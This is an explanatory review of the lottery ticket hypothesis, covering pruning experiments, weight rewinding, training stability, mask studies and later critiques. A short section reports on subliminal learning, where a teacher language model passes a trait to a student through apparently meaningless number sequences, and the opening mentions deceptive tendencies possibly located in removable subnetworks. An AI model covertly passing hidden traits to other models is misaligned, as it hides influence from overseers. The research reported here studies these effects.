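# What Michael Carbin's lottery ticket work implies about trained neural networks

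## The pruning experiment and what Carbin concluded from it

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, a claim about how neural networks learn, in 2018. In a pruning experiment, they had found that a large network contains a much smaller one that can learn the same task alone, provided each remaining connection starts from the random number it had in the large network. Other researchers have since used the result as evidence about why oversized networks train well and whether training favours simple solutions. Some AI safety researchers have asked whether a capability, or a tendency to deceive, might sit in a part of a network that one could find and remove.

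A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies and adds them in layers of simple units, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each possible label. The multipliers are called weights. Before training, a program sets each weight to a small random value, which is called initialization. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on example data, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes thousands of small corrections, each based on a small random batch of examples. Pruning a network means deleting some of its weights, in effect fixing them at zero.

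Most networks in use are overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than they seem to need to represent what they learn. Pruning is the main evidence for this. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) reports that more than 90% of a trained network's weights can be deleted without reducing its accuracy. That figure comes from the image classifiers of the 2010s. For large language models, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that low-compute, single-step pruning methods fail when they remove much more than 70% of the weights, though an iterative method has preserved performance with 90% removed.

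Researchers had tried training the small network from the start, but pruned networks learned badly when given new random weights. They usually concluded that a network needs the extra size to learn, even if it doesn't need it once trained. Frankle and Carbin's smallest example is exclusive-or, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can represent it perfectly with two hidden units (units between input and output). But in 1,000 attempts from random starts, two-unit networks reached zero error 17.6% of the time, and ten-unit networks 92.9% of the time.

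The question came from Frankle, the doctoral student and first author, and the paper was his first machine learning publication. In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, he dates the idea to February 2018 and calls it a naive question that came from reading a few papers on pruning. Carbin, who was his adviser, leads MIT's Programming Systems Group, which studies software that has to run with uncertain inputs, approximate calculations or unreliable hardware. That background shows in how he later interpreted the result.

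### Iterative magnitude pruning

Write θ₀ for the list of a network's starting weights, and m for a mask: a list of the same length, with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Then f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) is the network's output for input x when the kept weights have their starting values and the others are zero. The procedure runs as follows:

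1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and save a copy. Set every entry of m to 1.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. In each layer, delete the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero, and update m.
4. Return every surviving weight to its saved value in θ₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as small as desired.

Step 4, the reset, is the new part. Song Han and colleagues had pruned small weights in 2015, but they wanted to compress a finished network, so they let the surviving weights keep their trained values. Frankle and Carbin wanted to know whether the surviving weights could have been trained alone. They also tried resetting only at the end, but resetting after every round gave faster learning and higher accuracy at small sizes. One big cut takes far less compute than many small ones because it needs only one training run, but it works less well. In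 the first version of the paper, accuracy began to fall at 15% density (the fraction of weights remaining) after a single cut, while iterative pruning maintained the full network's accuracy down to 2.8% density. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) notes that pruning 20% per round is still typical.

Whether the result counts as a winning ticket depends on a comparison with the full network. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (its error on held-out examples) at training step j, with test accuracy a. Train the subnetwork from m ⊙ θ₀ with the mask held fixed, and let it reach its own lowest validation loss at step j′ with accuracy a′. It is a winning ticket if it meets three conditions:

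- j′ ≤ j, so it learns at least as fast;
- a′ ≥ a, so it is at least as accurate;
- ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|, so the number of ones in the mask is far below the number of weights in the full network.

Validation loss typically falls, reaches a minimum, and then rises as the network starts to overfit its training data. The paper measures speed by the training step at which this minimum occurs, which is also where one would stop training early. "Far below" has no fixed threshold.

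### Results on small image networks

The main test used LeNet-300-100, a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs and ten outputs, so it has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights. Each round of pruning keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so a fraction 0.8ⁿ is left after n rounds. The measured fractions are slightly higher because Frankle and Carbin pruned the output layer by only 10% a round to avoid cutting off an output.

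| Rounds | 0.8ⁿ | Density in LeNet | Weights left | Result from the original starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 51.3% | about 136,500 | faster than the full network, slower than at 21.1% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 21.1% | about 56,100 | early stopping 38% sooner than in the full network |
| 15 | 3.5% | 3.6% | about 9,500 | back to the full network's performance |

Removing four-fifths of the weights therefore made the network learn faster. Accuracy rose too, by a few tenths of a percentage point at best.

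As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each winning ticket's mask, drew new starting weights from the same random distribution, and trained again. On MNIST, at 21% density, the network with fresh weights took 2.51 times as long to reach early stopping as the winning ticket did, and was half a percentage point less accurate. Later retellings overstate this gap. MIT News' *Smarter training of neural networks* (2019) said that pruned networks "wouldn't learn" without their initial weights, and Frankle has used similar words, but the MNIST networks did learn, only more slowly and slightly less accurately.

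Frankle and Carbin ran further checks to narrow down what is special about the original values. Drawing new weights from the distribution of values in the winning tickets helped little, so their overall spread doesn't explain the effect. The exact values don't seem to matter much either. Adding random noise half as large as the spread of the original initialization barely changed accuracy, and with noise three times that spread, the tickets still did better than tickets given fresh weights. The winning weights also moved further during training than the weights that pruning removed, so they did not start out close to their final values. However, a method that keeps large weights will tend to select weights that have grown.

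The same pattern held for Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, small convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across an image) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. At their best, winning tickets reached early stopping 3.5 times as fast as the full network in Conv-2 and Conv-4 and 2.5 times as fast in Conv-6, and gained 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. With fresh weights, the mask (the pruned pattern of connections) had no measurable advantage over a random pattern of the same size in these networks. It did have an advantage in LeNet, perhaps because the edges of an MNIST image are blank and a mask can exclude those pixels.

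Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference worried in 2018 that Frankle and Carbin had tuned the training settings until the effect appeared. They had some reason to worry, since Frankle admits to having made up most of the networks because he was unfamiliar with the standard ones. NeurIPS rejected the paper. A later version had some thirty extra pages of results showing that the effect held up across different settings, and it won a best paper award at another conference, ICLR, in 2019. But the experiments covered only small image classifiers, and the original procedure runs into trouble on larger networks. For those, Frankle (2023), in the doctoral thesis *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found such subnetworks only from a point slightly after training begins.

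### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The paper's first claim, the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a randomly initialized dense network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original starting weights, matches the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. Iterative magnitude pruning tests this directly, since each winning ticket it finds is an example of such a subnetwork. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because a different search might have succeeded.

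The lottery ticket conjecture makes the further causal claim that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets. Frankle and Carbin call this an "untested conjecture". Training a ticket alone shows that it can learn without the rest of the network, but other evidence is needed to show that the full network learned by means of that ticket.

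The first version of the paper combined the hypothesis with an explanation of why training succeeds. The hypothesis was that training succeeds if one of the subnetworks has a lucky initialization, and the surrounding text gave that luck as the reason for success. On this view, a network with m units is a collection of overlapping subnetworks of every smaller size, each with its own random initialization. Ten hidden units contain 45 different pairs, and only one pair needs a good initialization to learn exclusive-or. When Frankle and Carbin pruned ten-unit networks down to two units and reset the remaining weights to their initial values, those pairs reached zero error about 80% of the time, against 17.6% for pairs with new random weights. These results fit the explanation, but they would also fit one in which all ten units help during training and pruning afterwards picks out a pair that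 happens to be able to solve the task alone.

### Carbin's reading

"This large structure is like buying a big bag of tickets," Carbin told MIT News in 2019, in his best-known remark on the subject. He added that only a few of the tickets will make the buyer rich, and that the remaining science is to identify them without seeing the winning numbers first. This is a fair description of the experiment, since winning tickets exist and Frankle and Carbin could find them only after training. But as an explanation of why big networks train well, it relies on the conjecture, which the paper left untested. Carbin also said he was surprised that resetting a network that already performed well often produced a better one, and he took this as a sign that ordinary training leaves room for improvement.

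Carbin gave a fuller statement the same year in *Overparameterization*, an essay for programming-language researchers. He argues that ordinary software is overparameterized too, in the sense that it does more computation than the task requires. A programmer may store every number at high precision, for example, because it is hard to work out the precision that each operation needs. The general-purpose version is easier to write and maintain, but it runs slower and uses more energy than a version adapted to its domain. Carbin sees the same tradeoff in large neural networks, which are easy to train but take a lot of computation to run.

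For years, programmers had sped up programs by skipping some passes of a loop and accepting a small error, a technique called loop perforation. Pruning a neural network does the same thing. In code, a network layer is a loop within a loop that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Deleting a weight amounts to skipping one pass of the inner loop, and deleting a whole unit amounts to skipping a pass of the outer one.

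Carbin then asks whether the excess is necessary, and concludes from the lottery ticket results that a much smaller network can be trained from scratch for standard problems. The essay defines an overparameterized model as one with more parameters than data points. The 3.6% LeNet ticket is well below that threshold, with about 9,500 weights to MNIST's 60,000 training images, yet it matches the full network. But the software analogy fails here, because Carbin assumes that a developer with a specification and enough patience could write the lean program directly, and nobody could do that for the lean network. Carbin concedes that his and Frankle's approach "still requires training the full network". The essay also states the hypothesis for *any* randomly initialized network, which is a broader claim than a handful of small image classifiers can support.

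### Frankle's reading in 2026

In an interview with Ella Scallan, *Embracing empiricism* (2026), Frankle says the main finding is that "maybe there isn't a difference" between the capacity a network needs to learn something and the capacity it needs to know it. The claim in the earlier notice for his thesis defence, that the two are similar, was slightly firmer.

This is right in one sense, because 56,000 weights can learn MNIST as well as 266,200 once someone supplies the mask and the starting values. But Frankle and Carbin got the mask by training the full network and then six successively smaller ones. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that "the capacity needed to learn" is small if that includes the capacity needed to discover which small network will work.

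Scallan also asked whether anyone had found a better way to get the tickets. "I haven't seen anything," Frankle replied. He said the other methods were sometimes more efficient but lower in quality, and that the problem was no longer worth working on. His answer is a bit too dismissive of recent work. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports better accuracy from pruning gradually during a single training run, though a sparse network that is accurate at the end of training might not have been able to train alone from the start.

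Arora and Teuscher (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*. Their method trains the full network briefly, freezes it, and searches for a mask that keeps the sparse network's outputs close to the full network's. On ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, with 1.44% of the weights left, it reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 320 passes through the data. Iterative pruning, with weights reset to an early training step, reached 80.9% after 3,058 passes. With 0.7% of the weights left, the new method reached 74.0% in eight minutes, compared with 68.3% in 95 minutes for iterative pruning. The new method can therefore find comparable subnetworks without training the large network to the end, but it is clearly more accurate only at extreme sparsity. A full ResNet-20 scores above 90% on this task, so at those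 densities neither method's subnetworks are winning tickets by the 2019 definition.

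## How much the starting weights matter

Experiments after the original lottery ticket paper, including several by Frankle and Carbin, suggest that a subnetwork's success depends much less on lucky starting weights than the phrase "winning ticket" implies, and more on the first part of training and on the mask. Frankle and Carbin did have some early evidence that the starting weights mattered, since on small networks, subnetworks with the same mask but fresh weights learned more slowly and less accurately.

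### What the luck could consist of

The distance that LeNet's winning weights moved during training is evidence against the simplest kind of luck, that they started near the values they needed. Their starting size might matter instead, since the weights that survived pruning in LeNet's later layers tended to start out large. If the small weights never mattered, they could be removed before training, but when Frankle and Carbin tried this, the resulting networks did even worse than winning tickets given new random starting weights.

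The sign of each starting weight seems to matter more than its exact size. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that a ticket with new random weights can still train well if each new weight keeps the old one's sign. This fits the earlier finding that tickets tolerate a lot of added noise. So on small networks, the useful information in the starting weights is fairly coarse.

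### The dispute over VGG-19

Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that pruned networks train well from new starting weights. One example was VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights. They removed up to 80% of its weights, drew new starting values for the rest, and still matched the full network's accuracy after training.

Frankle and Carbin ran the same test and got the same result as Liu at that level of pruning. With more pruning, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights left, and those networks did much worse with new starting weights. Their explanation is that a network with plenty of spare weights can tolerate both pruning and new starting weights, while a very sparse one needs good starting weights. This seems plausible based on size alone, since VGG-19 at 20% density still has 4 million weights, about 15 times as many as the whole of LeNet.

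However, the very sparse tickets appeared only after Frankle and Carbin changed the learning rate, which controls how big a correction SGD makes at each step. At VGG-19's standard rate of 0.1, the original starting weights gave no advantage over fresh ones. At 0.01 the advantage came back, but the subnetworks stayed slightly less accurate than the full network. To get winning tickets, they had to use warmup, raising the rate gradually from zero to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps. On a 20-layer residual network (one with shortcut connections between layers), even warmup didn't produce tickets at the standard rate, so they had to lower it to 0.03, and they didn't know why.

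### Testing whether training has settled

A likely explanation came from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a paper that Carbin co-authored. SGD goes through the training examples in random order, often with random changes such as flipping an image. The paper asks whether this randomness affects which solution a network ends up with. The test works as follows:

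1. Train a network for k steps, then make two copies of it.
2. Train both copies to the end on different random data orders. Call the final weights W₁ and W₂.
3. Build a series of networks between them, with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for 30 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. At α = ½, each weight is the plain average of the two.
4. Take the highest error along this line and subtract the average error of the two trained copies.

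The difference is the network's instability. A network counts as stable to SGD noise if its instability is below two percentage points, because both copies have then reached the same connected region of low error. An unstable network has a barrier of high error between its two copies.

LeNet was stable from the start. In the larger networks, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing when the copies split at initialization. But all became stable after some training, and their pruned subnetworks did so at least as early. The table shows when this happened, with the share of training completed in brackets. An epoch is one pass through the training data. ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

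| Network and data | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | initialization | initialization |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (about 1.5%) | step 1,000 (about 1.5%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every pair of copies for a full-length run after the split, and the instability was the same.

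At high levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable. When ResNet-20 was pruned to 16.8% of its weights and those weights were reset to their starting values, as in the original procedure, it reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the full network. The same mask with new random starting weights reached 88.8%, so the original starting values gave no advantage here.

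The remedy was rewinding, which returns the surviving weights to their values at an early step k instead of step 0. The subnetworks began to match the full network at about the same k at which they became stable. This also helps explain why lower learning rates and warmup had made tickets appear, since those settings made the subnetworks stable from initialization.

So far, stability has only been shown to correlate with accuracy, and it isn't enough by itself, since randomly pruned LeNet subnetworks were close to stable but didn't match the full network's accuracy. The two properties also don't always go together at milder levels of pruning. In VGG-16, for instance, even random pruning can match the full network's accuracy while more than 16.8% of the weights remain, which fits well with what Liu found.

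By epoch 5, ResNet-50 has seen every ImageNet training photograph about five times, so weights rewound to that point are no longer a random draw. Frankle and colleagues therefore call these subnetworks "matching" rather than winning tickets. For large networks at standard settings, their evidence supports a claim about the network's state early in training, but the claim about initialization remains unsupported.

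### What the mask contributes

The procedure takes the mask from the end of training and applies it to weights from the beginning. The mask can therefore contain information learned during training, and two studies suggest that it contains a lot.

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020), Evci, Ioannou and colleagues compared tickets with the pruned networks they came from. They pruned a network during training to get what they call the pruning solution. Then they kept its mask, reset the surviving weights to their early values, and trained again. As a control, they trained a network with the same mask from newly initialized weights.

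For ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed, the retrained ticket ended up about five times closer to the pruning solution than the control did, in straight-line distance between their weights. No error barrier separated the ticket from the pruning solution, but one did separate the control from it. The ticket's predictions differed from the pruning solution's on 9.4% of test images, compared with 20.3% for the control and 16.2% for networks pruned from other random starts.

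Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruning solution they came from. On this view, the early weights are useful mainly because training can get from them to a solution that the full network has already found. This is compatible with the finding that ticket weights move a long way during training. In a small MNIST network, tickets started closer to the pruning solution than fresh weights did, but the distance was still 13.6, compared with 17.5 for fresh weights.

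*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains how a mask could guide retraining back to a low-error solution. A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Pruning fixes the deleted weights at zero, so the pruned network can only move within a flat slice of that space, which the mask specifies. When a round of pruning works, the slice passes through the connected low-error region around the previous round's solution, and retraining returns to that region. When pruning removes too many weights, the slice seems to miss the region, and accuracy drops.

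Finding the right slice helps only if SGD also reaches the right region within it. To test this, Paul and colleagues moved the rewound weights in random directions, by the same distance that a round of pruning moves them. At the sparsities where pruning worked, training still returned to the same region. Their account also explains why pruning in many small steps works better than pruning in one large step, since a large step is more likely to produce a slice that misses the region.

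They found that this continuity has a limit. Each solution connects to the next, but on ImageNet there was an error barrier between the earliest and the sparsest matching solutions. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, dispute the implication that the dense network and its sparse descendant may lie in different regions. Averaging two networks tends to produce one whose units vary less in their outputs, which artificially raises its error. When they corrected for this, the barrier between the dense and sparse networks stayed small. Both measurements could be right, because the correction changes the averaged network, which makes the test easier to pass.

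### Looking for tickets before training

If the starting weights contained the important information, it should be possible to choose a good mask by examining them. Several methods try to do this, including SNIP, which estimates how much each weight affects the error on a sample of data and removes the weights with the least effect. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, including Carbin, tested SNIP, two similar methods called GraSP and SynFlow, and plain magnitude pruning.

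All four methods generally did better than random pruning but worse than magnitude pruning after training. On VGG-16, the best of them could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 93.1% for pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of them could remove more weights than random pruning without losing accuracy.

The paper then reports two tests of the masks these methods produced. Shuffling each mask at random within each layer, so that every layer lost the same number of weights but different ones, left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Drawing new starting weights did not reduce accuracy either. The methods had therefore found useful proportions, such as how much to cut from each layer, but nothing useful about individual connections. Networks pruned by magnitude after training do lose accuracy under both changes.

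Frankle and colleagues also applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning later in training. Accuracy improved, and shuffling the masks now reduced it, so the methods were picking up something specific to individual weights. But the pruned networks matched the full one only when pruning came nearly halfway through training, if at all. These results suggest that much of what distinguishes a good mask can be detected only once the network has started learning, though the failure of four methods doesn't prove that the starting weights contain no usable information.

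### Moving a mask to new weights

Adnan and colleagues offer a different explanation for why masks fail with fresh weights. The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so if two units swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same function. Two networks trained from different starting weights might therefore learn similar units in different positions. A mask made for one network would then cut the wrong connections in the other.

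To test this, they trained both networks in full and matched each unit in A with the unit in B that responded most similarly to the same images. They rearranged A's mask to follow this matching, applied it to B's weights from an early epoch, and trained the result. The table shows test accuracy in percent. "Original" means A's mask with A's own weights.

| Network and data | Density | Weights from epoch | Original | B, mask unchanged | B, mask rearranged |
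|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0 | 89.45 | 88.47 | 88.59 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 25 | 91.43 | 88.78 | 89.97 |
| ResNet-20 at 16 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25 | 96.14 | 95.29 | 95.88 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10% | 25 | 70.74 | 64.77 | 66.37 |

Rearranging the mask closed about two-thirds of the gap on the wide network but only about a quarter on ImageNet, perhaps because the matching was less accurate there. The matching method is approximate and works better on wider networks.

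These results weaken the idea that one particular draw of weights was lucky, since a different draw can do nearly as well with a suitably rearranged mask. But the results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. With random weights at epoch 0, rearranging the mask gained only 0.12 percentage points on ResNet-20, within the variation between runs. The clear gains came with weights that had already trained for 25 epochs, out of 200 on CIFAR-10 and 80 on ImageNet. The main method also requires training both dense networks to the end, so it saves no computation. Adnan and colleagues present it as a way to understand tickets.

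The rearranged masks also led to more varied solutions. On ResNet-20, networks trained from them classified 10.7% of images differently from each other, compared with 3.5% for repeated runs of the same ticket. This supports the claim by Evci and colleagues that training an ordinary ticket leads to the same solution each time.

### Subliminal learning

Shared starting weights also matter in AI safety research on subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. A "teacher" language model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, generates sequences of numbers. A "student" model then trains only on those numbers and sometimes develops the same obsession. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently initialized models. They also argued theoretically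 that, under certain conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs pulls a student with the same initialization towards the teacher.

One proposal from an online forum for alignment researchers uses lottery tickets to explain this. In this account, the teacher and student would have the same winning ticket because they share an initialization. The teacher's trait would change the weights in that ticket, the student's training would adjust the same weights, and a low-error path between the two models would let the student drift towards the teacher. The proposal is speculative and includes suggested experiments but no results.

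The analogy has a basic problem. In the standard experiments, the teacher and student start from the same fully trained language model, so "initialization" means the starting point for extra training, whereas a winning ticket starts from random weights. The rewinding experiments are a closer comparison, but they used image classifiers that had completed only a small part of their training.

The evidence on whether models need to share a starting point is also mixed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they do, citing the instability work in support. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated families of language models.

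Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called rank determines the addition's capacity. A preference for wolves appeared in 8.9% of answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. At lower ranks, a single direction of change in each weight matrix accounted for most of the effect. Such a change usually spreads over many weights, so it doesn't look much like a sparse ticket.

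The most direct challenge is *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and architecture. It found that subliminal learning can occur between models that share none of these, and without LoRA. Transfer may still fail for particular pairs, as it did for Qwen and OLMo. But a mask picks out weights by their position, and models of different sizes don't have the same positions, so a shared ticket can't explain the transfer between them.

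## Whether training selects a subnetwork that is already there

The lottery ticket conjecture requires that good subnetworks exist in the random network and that SGD finds them. There is now plenty of evidence that they exist, and some need no training. The evidence that SGD finds them is much weaker, and recent tests on small networks go against the simplest version of the conjecture.

### Subnetworks that work without training

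Zhou and colleagues, who showed that the signs of the starting weights matter, also found masks that make an untrained network perform much better than chance. They trained a network and kept only the weights that ended up large and had the same sign as at the start. Then they returned those weights to their starting values and tested the network without further training. It classified 86% of MNIST digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A plain linear classifier does slightly better on MNIST, at about 88%. But when they used gradient descent to choose the mask directly, accuracy rose to 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10.

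The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the further claim that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with no weight training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes the best-known example, from Ramanujan and colleagues. Ramanujan's group found a subnetwork in a random Wide-ResNet50, a large image classifier, that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Their method gives every weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores while the weights stay frozen.

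Tsayag and Lindenbaum replaced the scores with adjustable gates that can close completely. With 90.5% of the weights removed, their untrained Wide-ResNet50 reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their untrained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, still fell well short of trained ones. Swin-T, for example, reached 80% with half its weights removed, compared with 87.26% for a fully trained version.

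Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork close to any given target network. Pensia and colleagues then showed that, for a target of width n and depth l, the random network need only be twice as deep and wider by a factor that grows like log(nl).

The logarithm comes from adding up subsets of random numbers. Several parallel weights in the random network can approximate one weight of the target, with the mask determining which ones are added together. Ten random weights have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sums, and twenty have over a million. Each extra weight doubles the number of sums, so a few more weights make the approximation much more precise.

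### Why existence isn't enough

The proofs work because there are so many possible masks, but for the same reason the proofs are weak evidence about training. LeNet-300-100 has 266,200 weights and therefore 2²⁶⁶²⁰⁰ possible masks, and finding a good one takes a lot of optimization. Tsayag and Lindenbaum tuned one gate per weight by gradient descent for 30 to 100 passes through the data, so their search adjusted about as many numbers as ordinary training would have.

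John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and the discussion below it that SGD would not select a subnetwork just because it could recognize dogs on its own. While the rest of the network is in place, the subnetwork's neurons also receive input from it, so none of them responds to dogs in particular. SGD strengthens connections that reduce the error, and these would not stand out as ones that do. Wentworth finds it plausible that a random network contains simple edge detectors, but not dog detectors, because the number of possible circuits grows far faster than the size of the network.

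A thought experiment in the same discussion takes this to the extreme, with a network that has several connections between every pair of neurons, weighted 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Deleting some connections and keeping others can produce any whole-number weight between any two neurons, and so almost any circuit of that size. But it would be odd to say that the original network had anything useful in it.

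Some commenters thought Wentworth's standard was too strict. If no single neuron responds to dogs but some weighted sum of neurons does, gradient descent could find that sum easily. Each weight also belongs to many subnetworks, so its gradient might reflect how much it helps the good ones compared with the bad ones. On this reading the conjecture could still be true, but it is vaguer, because SGD would favour weights that are useful on average without picking any particular subnetwork.

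*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum post that surveys this research, suggests a test that starts from one random network and finds two subnetworks, one by searching for a mask with the weights frozen and the other by iterative magnitude pruning. If the two subnetworks were almost identical, that would be strong evidence for the conjecture. The post doesn't carry out the comparison.

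The two methods' masks would overlap somewhat by chance alone, since two random masks that each keep 10% of the weights share about 10% of their choices. Both methods might also favour weights that start out large, so a fairer baseline would be a mask that keeps the largest starting weights. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because a network may contain many good subnetworks and the two methods could find different ones.

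### A race between neurons

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) gives the best account so far of how SGD could favour some parts of a network. It covers networks that learn to sort inputs into two classes using one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive total input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The parts in this account are whole neurons, whereas Frankle and Carbin's tickets are sets of weights scattered through the network.

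A neuron's incoming weights form a vector, which points in some direction in the space of possible inputs. The training data give each neuron a target direction. Early in training this is roughly the sum of the examples from one class minus the sum of those from the other, counting only examples that activate the neuron. Training then goes as follows:

1. Neurons turn towards their target directions while hardly growing.
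2. When a neuron gets close, its weights start to grow, and they grow faster the closer it is.
3. The neurons that arrive first become large enough to reduce the error. Every neuron's gradient depends on the remaining error, so the late ones slow down and stay small.

Let δ be the angle between a neuron's incoming weights and its target direction, λ the learning rate, t the training time, and ‖γ‖ the strength of the training signal, which stays roughly constant until the error falls. For two neurons α and β with the same target, Pinson gives the ratio of their sizes as

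exp(λ‖γ‖(cos δα − cos δβ)t).

If the cosines are 0.9 and 0.6 and λ‖γ‖t = 20, the exponent is 20 × 0.3 = 6, and the ratio is e⁶, or about 400. Pinson defines a neuron's size as the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights. The derivation in the paper's appendix gives twice the exponent for that product, so the formula fits each length separately.

This example only works if the weights start out tiny. To become 400 times as large as the other neuron, the better one must grow by a factor of e¹⁸, about 66 million, while the error stays flat. If it could grow only a hundredfold before the error began to fall, it would end up less than five times as large as the other.

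The experiments show a similar dependence on the starting scale. Pinson trained a 250-neuron network to distinguish greyscale pictures of planes and cats from pictures of cars and birds. With 200 images and very small starting weights, a neuron's angle early in training predicted its final size very well. Many neurons also came to point the same way, and merging them left 150 neurons and raised the loss by 0.1%. At an ordinary starting scale, the exponential growth was less clear, and merging neurons affected the loss.

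With 2,000 images the growth was even less clear, though the angles remained predictive. Pinson expected this because the network would now have fewer parameters than examples. But the network's 250 neurons had 1,024 inputs each, or 256,000 incoming weights in total, so it was still heavily overparameterized. The batch size also changed from 4 to 32, so it is hard to tell how much the extra data mattered.

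*Feature Purification* (2020) proves, for a simplified setting, that a neuron which starts out well aligned with one feature of the data will grow towards that feature fastest. With d features, a network needs only slightly more than d neurons, about d^1.001, for every feature to have at least one such neuron.

*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) studies a simpler case, a noisy version of exclusive-or. The data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, and the network needs a neuron pointing into each quadrant. If neurons start in random directions, four neurons cover all four quadrants about 9% of the time, and ten do so about 78% of the time. So in this task, extra neurons improve the odds of a good start, much as the conjecture says.

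In these examples, SGD selects a good starting direction. The neuron still has to turn and grow to become useful, and the neurons that are ahead early in training don't always stay ahead. Pinson points out that some groups of neurons learn later than others, so early pruning could remove them before they learn. Target directions can also shift once the error starts to fall, so neurons that started in poor directions can still become useful.

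### Testing the lottery directly

In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) tested whether a network always trains successfully if it contains a winning ticket, meaning a subnetwork whose starting weights let it succeed when trained alone. They trained small "student" networks to copy a "teacher" network with four hidden neurons, and collected the starting weights from which a four-neuron student succeeded. Then they added a fifth neuron with random weights and trained again. The larger network succeeded in only about 65% of runs, even though it contained a winning ticket every time.

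They also took winning tickets from Conv-6, one of Frankle and Carbin's image networks, and restored some of the pruned connections. They chose these connections' weights to oppose the ticket's first training step as strongly as possible, and accuracy fell. The test is contrived, since ordinary random weights would be much less disruptive, but the extra neuron in the student networks did have ordinary random weights.

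A lottery also implies that more tickets should improve the odds very quickly. An eight-neuron network contains 70 different groups of four neurons. If each group had, say, an independent 10% chance of success, the network would fail only 0.06% of the time. Martinelli and colleagues measured failure rates that fell far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts. The groups share neurons, so they aren't independent, and each trains on an error that all the others affect.

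Two ways of counting fewer chances gave predictions closer to the measured rates, which fell between the two. One counts only groups that share no neurons, and the other counts each neuron as a separate chance. So a wider network may well have more chances to succeed, but far fewer than its number of subnetworks suggests.

Martinelli and colleagues argue that winning tickets do so well alone, even though they can fail inside a larger network, because pruning after training selects for two things. The surviving weights must be able to learn the task, and the deleted weights must have shrunk towards zero during training, so that removing them does little harm. The conjecture accounts for only the first condition.

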